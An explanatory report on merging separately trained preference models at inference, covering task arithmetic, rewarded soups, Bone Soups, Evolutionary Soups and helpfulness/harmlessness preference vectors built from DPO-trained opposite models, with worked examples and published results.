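# Combining separately trained preferences in language models at inference

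## What preferences, task vectors and model merging are

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further on judgements about which of two answers is better. Those judgements can concern different qualities, such as how helpful an answer is or how much harm it could do. Developers commonly train for all these qualities in a single run. In a newer family of methods, they train a separate copy of the model for each quality, store the change each run made to the weights, and mix those changes in chosen amounts when the model is used.

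People want different things from the same model. Suppose a nurse and a fourteen-year-old type the same question about overdoses. The nurse needs a full answer with figures, and most people would want the teenager to get a more careful one. Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, write that a model under very strict constraints refuses legitimate questions, while a permissive one gives harmful answers. Normal training fixes one compromise between strictness and permissiveness in the model's weights, and changing it means training again. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, also object that if the trade-off has to be settled before training, engineers settle it for users whose wishes they don't yet know.

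### Preference data

Each example in a preference dataset contains a prompt, a response that annotators preferred, and a response that they rejected. Much of the work on helpfulness and harmlessness uses one public dataset, which Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built from 44,600 prompts and 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. It contains 166,800 comparisons between answers. For many of these, annotators working with suggestions from GPT-4 judged separately which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful.

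The labels for helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. One prompt in the dataset asks how to break into a government database. Both answers describe phishing emails, and the annotators judged one of them more helpful and also more harmful. Ji and colleagues warned their annotators to expect this, since accuracy and detail make an answer to a dangerous question more dangerous. The two labels don't always conflict, though. When a prompt asked how to bribe an official without leaving evidence, the annotators judged the answer that referred the user to a lawyer both more helpful and less harmful. The annotation rules even rank a refusal with an explanation as more informative than one without. The conflict therefore occurs mostly on prompts where helping is itself harmful, and a method that does well on ordinary prompts may not have been tested on these.

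These labels are noisy, with crowdworkers and the researchers agreeing on 83.8% of cases. The order of the answers also varies between papers. In the harmlessness data, Ji and colleagues list the more harmful answer first because they use the data to train a model that scores harm, while Liang and colleagues list the more harmless one first. Anyone who confused the two orders would train a model for the opposite of what they intended.

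### How preferences get into the weights

Preference training normally starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example prompts with good answers until it gives such answers a high probability. In this report, *base model* means the resulting checkpoint, which can follow instructions, although elsewhere the term often means a model without any instruction training. A *single-preference model* is a copy of the base model that developers train further on only one preference.

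The older route from preferences to weights goes through a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption behind it, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores differ by 1, the better response should win about 73% of the time; if they differ by 2, about 88%. Training fits the scores to the recorded choices. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to maximise

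$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π_θ is the model in training, and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The second term measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are and penalizes the difference, with β setting the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the model can start producing strange text that is unlike the reward model's training data and that the reward model scores wrongly.

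The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. It divides each token's probability after an update by its probability before, and gives no extra credit for moving this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, for instance, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further benefit. The band discourages large updates because many small steps turn out to be safer than a few large ones.

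Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best model is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of r/β. Turning that equation round expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

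The awkward part is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains of the reward is a score that the model implicitly gives to each response:

$$s_\theta(y)=\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss compares the scores of the two responses in a triple, and developers can minimise it directly:

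$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The symbols are these:

- x is a prompt, y_w the preferred ("winning") response and y_l the rejected ("losing") one.
- 𝒟 is the dataset of triples, and 𝔼 the average over it.
- π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model in training, with weights θ, gives to response y, and π_ref(y | x) is the frozen reference model's probability for the same response.
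- β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference.
- σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the first step the two models are identical, so both scores are zero, σ(0) is one half, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. The loss then falls as y_w becomes more likely relative to y_l than it was in the reference model. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in the gradient. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

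DPO suits these methods because using the base model as π_ref gives every single-preference model the same reference point, and because swapping y_w and y_l in the data yields a model trained for the reverse preference without new labels. Liang and colleagues use this swap to obtain the pairs of opposite models from which they derive their preference vectors.

### Task vectors

It helps now to forget the network's layers and treat a model's weights as one long list of numbers. Fine-tuning changes the list a little. If a toy model has the weights (0.50, −1.20, 0.30) before fine-tuning and (0.53, −1.25, 0.30) afterwards, the difference is (0.03, −0.05, 0). That difference is the *task vector*. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, gave it its name and showed that people could do sums with it. Writing θ₀ for the starting weights, θ_t for the weights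 after fine-tuning on task t, and η for a coefficient that somebody chooses,

$$\tau_t=\theta_t-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}}=\theta_0+\eta_1\tau_1+\eta_2\tau_2+\dots$$

With a single vector, η = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and η = 0 gives the starting model. Setting η = 0.5 puts the weights halfway between the two, and a negative η moves them from the starting model in the direction opposite to fine-tuning.

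Many single-preference models are trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA* (2021) introduced this technique, which freezes the original weights and trains only two thin matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. On GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. The product, written ΔW in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), is the difference from the starting weights, so a LoRA adapter is a task vector in compressed form.

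Neural networks are far from linear in their weights, so half of a change to the weights need not produce half of the change in behaviour. There was therefore no strong reason to expect arithmetic on task vectors to work, and the evidence that it does is experimental. In the experiment closest to preferences, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model that is very small by current standards, on toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. They sampled a thousand texts from each version and measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where a lower figure means better prediction of ordinary text.

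| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to increase its loss on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |

The random-vector row shows that the direction of the change mattered, since a change of equal length in an arbitrary direction had no effect. Subtraction also worked better than training on polite comments. An image model gave a similar result: subtracting the vectors for eight classification tasks lowered its average accuracy on them from 64.8% to 19.0%, and lowered its accuracy on an unrelated control task by 2.6 percentage points.

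To test addition, Ilharco and colleagues used the same eight tasks, which range from traffic signs to satellite pictures, and measured how much of each specialist's accuracy a combined model kept. Models combining two vectors kept 98.9% on average, and the best model combining all eight kept 91.2%, so interference grew slowly as vectors were added. The vectors for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, and Ilharco and colleagues guessed that this is why adding them causes so little interference. The exceptions were related tasks, such as two that both involve reading digits. Helpfulness and harmlessness may therefore be harder to combine, because annotators judge both on the same answers. The results for text were also less impressive than those for images. The researchers searched 427 public checkpoints for vectors that would improve a text model on four tasks, and the best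 ones raised its average score from 78.1 to 78.6.

In all these experiments, the researchers picked the coefficients by testing candidates on held-out data. The results don't imply that a user could adjust a coefficient and get proportionate effects.

Task arithmetic has held up better than its successors. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) tested six merging methods on four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. Only plain task arithmetic reliably beat the starting model across sixteen benchmarks, generally by less than 1%. The benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, so the results are little evidence about preferences, but they show how small the benefit can be when the fine-tuned models weren't chosen to work together.

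### Averaging, and the meaning of merging

Developers often fine-tune a model dozens of times on one task with different settings, keep the best result and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the models' weights instead. From 58 versions of a large image classifier they built a "greedy soup": starting with the best model, they tried adding each of the others in turn and kept it only if the average did no worse on held-out images. The final soup combined 14 models and reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark. The best single model reached 90.78%, even though they chose that model using the test data. In a second experiment with 72 models, the greedy soup reached 81.03% and the best single model 80.38%, while averaging all 72 gave 79.97%. The gains were smaller on text classification, between zero and 0.7 points for the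 language model BERT.

Averaging and adding are closer than they look. If the mixing weights λ sum to one, then

$$\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\tau_i$$

so an average is a sum of task vectors whose coefficients have to share a fixed budget. With two models, giving one of them more means giving the other less. Task arithmetic lifts the restriction: both vectors can go in at full strength, or one of them negatively. *Model merging* covers both. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define it as combining the parameters of several networks into one without additional training. Rame and colleagues carried averaging over to models that each trained on a different reward.

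### Why the models must share a starting point

None of this works on two arbitrary models, even if they have the same architecture, because the units inside a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, reorders the network's parameters without changing the function it computes. A layer of ten units has about 3.6 million such orderings. Two networks trained separately will almost certainly have different ones, so averaging them position by position blends units with unrelated roles. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model avoid this problem because, as Song and Zheng explain, pre-training has already given each unit its role and fine-tuning mostly leaves that role unchanged.

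Distance matters too. Think of the loss as a landscape over all possible weights, in which good models lie in valleys, or basins. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights end up close together in one basin, while models trained from random weights do not. Inside a basin the straight line between two models stays low, a property with the name *linear mode connectivity*. Song and Zheng give a bound for the midpoint,

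$$\mathcal{L}\!\left(\tfrac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big)\le\tfrac{K}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

where K limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halve the distance between the models and the worst possible damage falls to a quarter. It also fits the finding by Ilharco and colleagues that high learning rates hurt combined models more than individual ones.

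The shared starting point has to be a trained model. Wortsman and colleagues recount an earlier experiment in which two image classifiers started from the same random weights and saw the same data in a different order. Averaging their weights produced a model that did no better than chance. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) describe a partial exception in *Git Re-Basin*. They reordered the units of one independently trained image network to match another's and could then merge the two without loss, though they also found a case where this fails.

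Starting from the same pre-trained model also does not guarantee that merging will work. For language tasks, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning one pre-trained model can lead to a small set of separate basins. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that merging models fine-tuned for different target languages lost most of what each had gained. A single model trained on four of the languages together did about as well as the specialists, so a lack of network capacity does not explain the loss.

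### The Pareto front, and what "at inference" means

Researchers score a combined model on each preference separately, so they can plot it as a point on a graph. Suppose model A scores 8 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, B scores 5 and 7, and C scores 4 and 6. C is worse than B on both, but neither A nor B is better overall because each scores higher on one preference. The *Pareto front* is the set of models, like A and B, for which nobody can raise one score without lowering another. A single training run yields at most one point on the front, and researchers hope merging will let them reach many points from a few runs. Rame and colleagues concede that the true front is unknown in practice, since better data or a better algorithm could always push it outwards. A claim that a method reaches the front therefore means that it matches the best models trained for comparison.

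The phrase "at inference" is slightly loose here, because the weights are merged once, before the model starts to answer. The coefficients are chosen after all training has finished, and Liang and colleagues report that recombining the weights takes seconds and needs no graphics processor. The merged weights then stay the same for every word, and the model takes no more computation to run than any other model of its size. But each setting applies to a whole copy of the model, so two users who want different coefficients need two sets of merged weights, or have to wait while the server rebuilds one.

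## Averaging models that were each trained on one reward

Suppose a developer has one reward model that scores summaries for completeness and another that scores them for accuracy, and expects users to disagree about how much each should count. The direct solution is to train a separate model for every compromise, each on its own weighted total w₁r₁ + w₂r₂. With preference weights in steps of 0.1, that takes 11 training runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 286 for four. Rame and colleagues proposed training only one model per reward and reaching the compromises by averaging the weights:

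$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

The method is called rewarded soups, after the model soups of Wortsman and colleagues. It is now a standard baseline, and Liang and colleagues compare their preference vectors against it. All the models start from the same base model and are trained in the same way, except for the reward. To choose the mixing weights λ, the developer either tries a range of values on held-out prompts and keeps the best for the user, or sets λ equal to w. *Spectral Souping* (2026) instead learns the mixture from a user's feedback while the system is in use.

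One argument for the method is that adding a reward takes only one more training run and leaves the existing models unchanged. The runs can also take place on separate machines that never exchange data. Rame and colleagues also argue that any single reward model is a rough proxy for what people want and reflects the small group whose judgements went into it. With several proxies and an adjustable mixture, a developer can come closer to a particular user's wishes after training, and only has to change λ if those wishes change. The mixture also makes the choice of compromise explicit.

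### Linear mode connectivity

Averaging depends on linear mode connectivity between the trained models. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), which credits the concept to Frankle and colleagues, defines it to mean that the loss does not rise significantly above that of the worse model anywhere on the straight line between the two.

Rame and colleagues needed a version for several rewards, and theirs is more demanding. For every reward R_k and every choice of mixing weights, they require

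$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

If the helpfulness model scores 8 for helpfulness and the harmlessness model scores 4, the model halfway between them must score at least 6. The same must hold for harmlessness. If both conditions hold, the averaged models lie on or above the straight line between the two originals on a graph with one reward on each axis.

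Rame and colleagues also hypothesize that the averages trace out the Pareto front. If this holds, then for any user whose true reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, some λ gives the best possible model. They call both this and the connectivity hypothesis working hypotheses, since nobody has proved either for real networks. The Pareto hypothesis is much stronger because it compares an average with every model that the same training procedure could have produced, not only with the models that were averaged.

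Connectivity may also depend on the training method. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) reports interpolations between LoRA adapters trained with different methods and tested on school mathematics problems. Adapters from supervised fine-tuning and two reward-based methods lay in the same loss basin. But on the path from one of these to an adapter trained with DPO, the loss rose sharply past the halfway point. The test penalises the DPO model for its longer solutions, which probably accounts for part of the rise. The test also did not cover an average of two DPO models, which is the case that matters most for preferences.

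### The language-model experiments

In their main text experiments, Rame and colleagues started with an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B and used PPO to train a separate LoRA adapter for each reward. The tasks were summarising Reuters news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. As the interpolation weight λ moved from 0 to 1, the averaged models scored above the straight line connecting the two original models' scores, and their curve passed through the score of a model trained on the average of the two rewards.

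For the two summary tasks, they also trained joint models at several other preference weights to compare whole fronts. They measured hypervolume, here the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on Reuters and 1.176 on Reddit, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for joint training. Averaging was therefore about 8% worse on Reuters and 1% better on Reddit, and it needed only two training runs, while joint training needed one for every point on the front. The result held when they doubled the length of training on Reuters, and a perplexity check showed no sign that averaging had damaged the language itself.

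These results are good, but most of the tasks used rewards that largely agree. Except in the summary tasks, the reward models all scored whether an answer was generally adequate, and they differed mainly in architecture and training. The prompts for the assistant task came from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, but no reward model scored harmlessness separately. The outputs were also only 16 to 32 tokens long.

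Rame and colleagues found that averaging did worse when rewards conflicted. In image captioning, fine-tuning on the metric METEOR lowered scores on the other metrics, and joint training beat averaging when METEOR was one of the two rewards. Results for image generation also worsened when they added a reward that conflicted with image quality. They suggest that conflicting rewards drive the models further apart in weight space, so models on the straight line between them may no longer perform well. However, averaging can still work when goals conflict. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) reports that averaging two motion-generation models, one tuned towards adversarial scenarios and the other towards realistic ones, gave results above the straight line between the two models' scores.

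### Six models for eight kinds of reader

A test with openly conflicting preferences came from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*. They defined two opposite preferences on each of three dimensions:

- expertise: an answer for a primary-school pupil, or one that only a doctoral student in the field could follow
- informativeness: a concise answer, or one with all the background
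- style: friendly and funny, or unfriendly

A user picks one of two options on each of three dimensions, which makes eight possible combinations. Jang and colleagues trained six models with PPO, one per preference, and averaged the three that matched each user's choices. Training six models instead of eight is a small saving, but the saving grows quickly with the number of dimensions. Ten dimensions would give 1,024 combinations from 20 models.

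Training started from Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA trained on instructions. For 10,000 prompts, GPT-4 chose which of two answers better fitted a single preference, and reward models were trained on those choices. The strongest baseline trained one model jointly on all eight combinations of preferences, with the user's preferences written into the prompt and the three rewards averaged.

Jang and colleagues evaluated the methods using 50 open-ended prompts with each of the eight combinations. A judge compared two answers on each of the three preferences, and the answer that won on more of them won the comparison. Ties did not count. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other five.

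| Method | GPT-4 as judge | 24 crowdworkers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, told nothing about preferences | 44.0% | 42.4% |
| Ordinary training on one general reward | 43.6% | 46.7% |
| Base model with preferences in the prompt | 51.7% | 44.7% |
| Imitation of preferred answers, all preferences together | 53.0% | 52.2% |
| Joint training with preferences in the prompt | 52.5% | 58.7% |
| Personalized soups | 55.2% | 55.3% |

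In direct comparisons with joint training, GPT-4 preferred averaging 53.0% of the time, but the crowdworkers preferred it only 43.8% of the time. GPT-4's slight preference could be chance, since it rests on at most 400 comparisons. The human judgements deserve more weight because GPT-4 also supplied the training labels, although joint training used those labels too. The crowdworkers clearly preferred averaging to prompting alone, choosing it in 62.5% of direct comparisons.

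The experiment provides less evidence about conflicting preferences than its list of preferences suggests. Each user takes one side of every dimension, so no merge combined the "friendly" and "unfriendly" models. The conflicts within a merge were milder, such as writing for a child while including all the background. Merging also dilutes the preferences. If all three are weighted equally, each task vector is added at only a third of its full strength.

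### An example with two weights

The clearest way to see when averaging should work is to shrink the model to two weights, x and y, and write down two rewards:

$$r_1=-\big[(x-1)^2+4y^2\big],\qquad r_2=-\big[4x^2+(y-1)^2\big]$$

Training on r₁ alone leads to (1, 0), and training on r₂ alone leads to (0, 1). Each model scores a perfect 0 on its own reward and −5 on the other, for an average of −2.5. The midpoint between the two models is (0.5, 0.5).

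| Model | Weights | r₁ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on r₁ | (1, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| Trained on r₂ | (0, 1) | −5 | 0 |
| Equal average of the two | (0.5, 0.5) | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Trained on r₁ and r₂ together | (0.2, 0.2) | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Averaging halves the loss, but joint training does better on both rewards because the two rewards are sensitive to different weights. The same error in x lowers r₂ four times as much as r₁, so a good compromise puts x close to the value that is best for r₂. The reverse is true for y, which should be close to the best value for r₁. An average cannot do both because it applies the same λ to every weight. No other λ matches joint training either, because (0.2, 0.2) is not on the line between the two models.

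If the factors of 4 become 1, both rewards curve equally in every direction. The midpoint is then the joint optimum, with −0.5 on each reward. The argument for averaging holds exactly in this case.

Rame and colleagues proved a general version. They assumed quadratic rewards, which is a fair approximation while the models stay close together, and also that each weight affects the rewards separately. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures on any weight, and let Δ be how much worse each model does than the other on the other's reward, assuming this is the same for both. For a user who gives the second reward a preference weight of w, the best average falls short of the best possible model by at most

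$$\frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2+M}\,\Delta$$

With M = 1 the shortfall is zero. In the example, M = 4, Δ = 5 and w = 0.5, which gives 0.45, exactly the gap between −0.8 and −1.25, so the example is a worst case for rewards of this shape. For a language model, M is hard to know because estimating the curvature for billions of weights takes a lot of compute. Rame and colleagues suggest giving each weight its own λ according to its curvature, but the compute required is an obstacle there too.

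The example also shows that the connectivity hypothesis can hold when the Pareto hypothesis is false, since −1.25 is well above the −2.5 on the straight line. Any reward that curves downwards in every direction will also put averaged models above the line. An experiment that finds them there shows that they are usable compromises, but only a comparison with joint training can show whether better ones exist.

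One could also drop the rule that the shares sum to one. If the base model were at (0, 0), it would already score −1 on each reward, which is better than the average of the two trained models, and adding 0.2 of each task vector would reach the joint optimum. This is easier with two weights than in a model with billions, because two vectors can reach every combination of two weights but only a tiny fraction of the combinations of billions of weights.

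### Training the ingredients on mixtures

A different repair keeps the averaging but changes what the ingredients learn. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, start from a quadratic example much like the one above and conclude that each model should see a little of the other rewards while it trains. Its main reward gets a share β, and the remaining rewards split what is left. For two rewards and β = 0.7, the ingredients train on

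$$h_1=0.7\,r_1+0.3\,r_2,\qquad h_2=0.3\,r_1+0.7\,r_2$$

In the two-weight example, this moves the two models being averaged to about (0.37, 0.10) and (0.10, 0.37). Their average is (0.23, 0.23) and scores about −0.805 on each reward, which is nearly the joint optimum. Averaging has to change the weights less because most of the compromise has already happened in training.

The mixing weights need a correction because neither ingredient was trained on a single reward. Xie and colleagues collect the training shares in a matrix B and solve Bλ = w for the mixing weights λ, so that the combined shares match the reward weights w that the user wants. With β = 0.7, a user who wants 0.6 of r₁ and 0.4 of r₂ gets mixing weights of 0.75 and 0.25. When Xie and colleagues used w as the mixing weights instead, the new ingredients did worse than rewarded soups on one of three question-answering trade-offs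 and only slightly better on the other two.

For stronger preferences, the same equation gives mixing weights outside the range from 0 to 1. A user who puts a weight of 0.9 on r₁ gets mixing weights of 1.5 and −0.5, so the method has to extrapolate beyond the models it trained. In the two-weight example, a user who cares only about r₁ gets a model that scores about −0.23, while rewarded soups would return the r₁ model, which scores a perfect 0. The method improves results in the middle of the front but makes them somewhat worse at the ends.

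It outperformed rewarded soups on every trade-off that Xie and colleagues tested. A larger hypervolume is better in their paper, whereas a smaller one is better in that of Rame and colleagues. With LLaMA-2 7B, hypervolume rose from 1.06 to 1.24 for helpfulness against harmlessness, from 1.12 to 1.24 for helpfulness against humour, and from 0.61 to 1.12 for two measures of summary quality. On the summaries, a method that controls the model through its prompt reached 1.23 but followed changes in the user's preferences less reliably. With the smaller model T5-large, the gains on question answering were modest, for example from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality against relevance.

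*Bone Soups* also reports larger hypervolumes than joint training on question answering. That comparison is weak because the fronts for joint training had only two or three points each, while those for the merged models had around ten, and more points tend to cover more area. Xie and colleagues also push their merged models further from the starting point, by an amount they tune on validation data, so the gains may not come entirely from the mixed rewards. The evaluation used reward models and GPT-4, with no human judges.

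The method loses some of the advantages of averaging. Every training run needs every reward, and adding a reward changes all the mixtures, which requires retraining all the ingredients. Choosing β takes additional trial runs, each a fifth of the normal length. If β is too low, the ingredients are so similar that changing λ has little effect.

### Changing the mixture from prompt to prompt

Rewarded soups and *Bone Soups* both use the same mixture for every prompt. A user who weights helpfulness and safety equally may still want a mostly helpful model for a question about holidays and a mostly safe one for a question about explosives. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) searched for the best λ for each prompt. Compared with setting λ equal to w, this raised the weighted reward by up to 13.1% for helpfulness and safety, and by up to 24.7% for summaries. These gains are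 upper limits because each λ was chosen after its scores were known.

Kong and colleagues leave the single-reward models unchanged and add a gate, a small network that takes the model's internal state at each layer as input and sets the mixing weights there. The method mixes the outputs of the adapters inside each layer, so there is no single set of averaged weights. They train the gate by evolutionary search rather than gradient descent. They start with 20 or 40 random gates, score them on a fresh batch of prompts, and create new ones by combining the weights of two parents and adding noise. They keep the gates that most enlarge the area under the front. After 30 to 105 generations, they choose the surviving gate with the highest total score, weighted by the user's preferences.

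The table shows the weighted reward for LLaMA-2 7B, scaled from 0 to 1 and averaged over 11 or 21 settings of the preference weights.

| Method | Helpfulness and safety | Summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.701 |
| Joint training, one model per setting | 0.709 | 0.659 | 0.746 |
| *Evolutionary Soups* | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.732 |

Plain averaging does poorly in the helpfulness and safety column, which is an unusually direct test of it on conflicting rewards. For a user who weights the two equally, the averaged model scored 0.517. The helpfulness model alone must have scored at least 0.492, because it reached 0.984 on its own reward and rewards on this scale cannot be negative. Averaging therefore improved this user's score by at most 0.025 over the helpfulness model, far less than in the two-weight example.

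The joint-training figure in that column may be unreliable. When all the preference weight is on safety, joint training has the same goal as training on safety alone, yet it scored 0.651 while the safety model scored 0.960. Kong and colleagues did not repeat their joint-training runs, and at least some of those runs evidently went wrong.

The gates' advantage over rewarded soups comes partly from how the models were chosen. Kong and colleagues chose the best available gate for each setting, but evaluated rewarded soups only at λ = w. For a user who gives safety a weight of 0.7, rewarded soups scored 0.651 and the gates scored 0.691. The safety model alone would have scored at least 0.672 for this user, so a better choice of λ would have closed half the gap without a gate. The benefit of separate mixing weights for each layer also depends on the base model. With LLaMA-2, a gate that used one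 mixture for all layers scored 0.750, against 0.776 for the full method, but with Qwen2-7B the scores were nearly equal, at 0.804 and 0.806.

The method also takes more computation to build and run. Training the single-reward models for all three tasks took 152 GPU hours, and evolving the gates took another 350. The total of 502 is still much less than the 929 GPU hours for joint training at every setting. But every adapter has to run for every token, and Kong and colleagues estimate that generating text with N adapters takes roughly N times as much computation as with a single merged model.

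Other work casts doubt on whether a system can learn to choose a mixture for each prompt. In *PaSM*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged pairs of publicly released checkpoints and scored the results for truthfulness, safety and calibrated confidence. Choosing perfectly for each prompt would have added 15 points out of 100 to the score of the best fixed mixture for each objective. But four learned selection methods, which they adapted from earlier work, scored between 67.2 and 67.9, while one fixed mixture per user preference scored 73.4. The mixtures mostly made the same mistakes, so switching away from a good default could fix few errors and risked spoiling correct answers. When they allowed switching only where held-out data showed a clear gain, their full system scored 73.5. They did not test *Evolutionary Soups*, and their checkpoints were not single-preference models, but a learned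 gate may capture very little of the gain possible from choosing perfectly.

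## Adding preference vectors taken from opposite models

Each model in a rewarded soup has learned something that a user might want. Liang and colleagues also train models on the opposite preferences. For harmlessness, they train one model to prefer the less harmful of two answers and another to prefer the more harmful one. They subtract the second model's weights from the first's to get a preference vector, which they add to the base model. They make a helpfulness vector the same way from another pair of models.

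### Four models and two subtractions

Liang and colleagues start with a pretrained model and fine-tune it on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with answers, to get the base model. Their preference data come from the dataset that Ji and colleagues built, with about 74,000 examples for training. In one copy of the data, the preferred answer is the more helpful one, and in another it is the less harmful one. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in each copy gives two more datasets. DPO then trains four copies of the base model, one on each dataset, and two subtractions give the preference vectors:

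$$\phi_{\text{helpful}}=\theta_{\text{helpful}+}-\theta_{\text{helpful}-},\qquad \phi_{\text{harmless}}=\theta_{\text{harmless}+}-\theta_{\text{harmless}-}$$

The plus sign marks a model trained on the original labels and the minus sign a model trained on the swapped ones. The final model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\eta_{\text{helpful}}\,\phi_{\text{helpful}}+\eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

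Both coefficients are 1 unless a user changes them. Liang and colleagues chose this default because scores on validation data peaked near it.

As in task arithmetic, the coefficients don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a developer can raise η for harmlessness without changing η for helpfulness. Adding a new preference takes two more training runs and doesn't change the existing vectors. Liang and colleagues added a third and a fourth preference this way.

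The unwanted models are less extreme than one might expect because DPO learns from pairs. The model trained for unhelpfulness learns to favour the less helpful of two answers, which may still be reasonable. In an example from Liang and colleagues, the prompt asks how to traffic people by force or deception. The model trained for harmlessness refused, the one trained for harmfulness suggested a method, and the one trained for helpfulness also went along with the request. The model trained for unhelpfulness mostly repeated the question as a statement, so the opposite of a helpful answer in this data is a vague answer rather than a refusal.

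### What the subtraction cancels

The reason to train the unwanted models isn't obvious. The helpful model's task vector already points from the base model towards helpfulness. If the unhelpful model's task vector were equal and opposite, subtracting it would only double the length of the helpful model's vector.

Opposite models help if training also causes changes that have nothing to do with the preference. Both runs see the same prompts and the same answers, so some changes may happen whichever answer counts as better. Call this shared part c, and call the part that depends on the labels d. The task vectors of the two models and the preference vector are then

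$$\tau_+=c+d,\qquad \tau_-=c-d,\qquad \phi=\tau_+-\tau_-=2d$$

The subtraction removes c. Any two task vectors can be split this way, because c is their average and d is half their difference.

Suppose a model has only two weights, both zero in the base model, with c = (0, 1) and d = (2, 0). Training for helpfulness gives (2, 1) and training for unhelpfulness gives (−2, 1). The preference vector is their difference, (4, 0). The second weight rose by 1 in both runs, so the subtraction cancels that change. The two task vectors have a cosine similarity of −0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite directions.

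Liang and colleagues measured the same quantity on three models, averaging over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Base model | Helpful and unhelpful | Harmless and harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.652 | −0.607 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.711 | −0.677 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.496 | −0.467 |

The opposed runs move in broadly, but not exactly, opposite directions. If both task vectors have the same length, c makes up 14% of each vector's squared length at a cosine of −0.711 and 27% at a cosine of −0.467. The example's 20% is near the middle of this range.

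These cosines also say something about DPO. Let m be the difference between the scores that the model in training gives to the two answers, so that the usual loss is −log σ(m) and the loss on swapped labels is −log σ(−m). Their gradients are

$$-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma(m)\,\nabla m$$

At the first step m is zero, so the two gradients are exact opposites. If m changed linearly with the weights, and both runs saw the examples in the same order, the gradients would stay opposite throughout training. The cosine would then be −1, and the unwanted model would contain no new information. Most of c therefore probably comes from the network's non-linearity, with small contributions from details like weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly in both runs.

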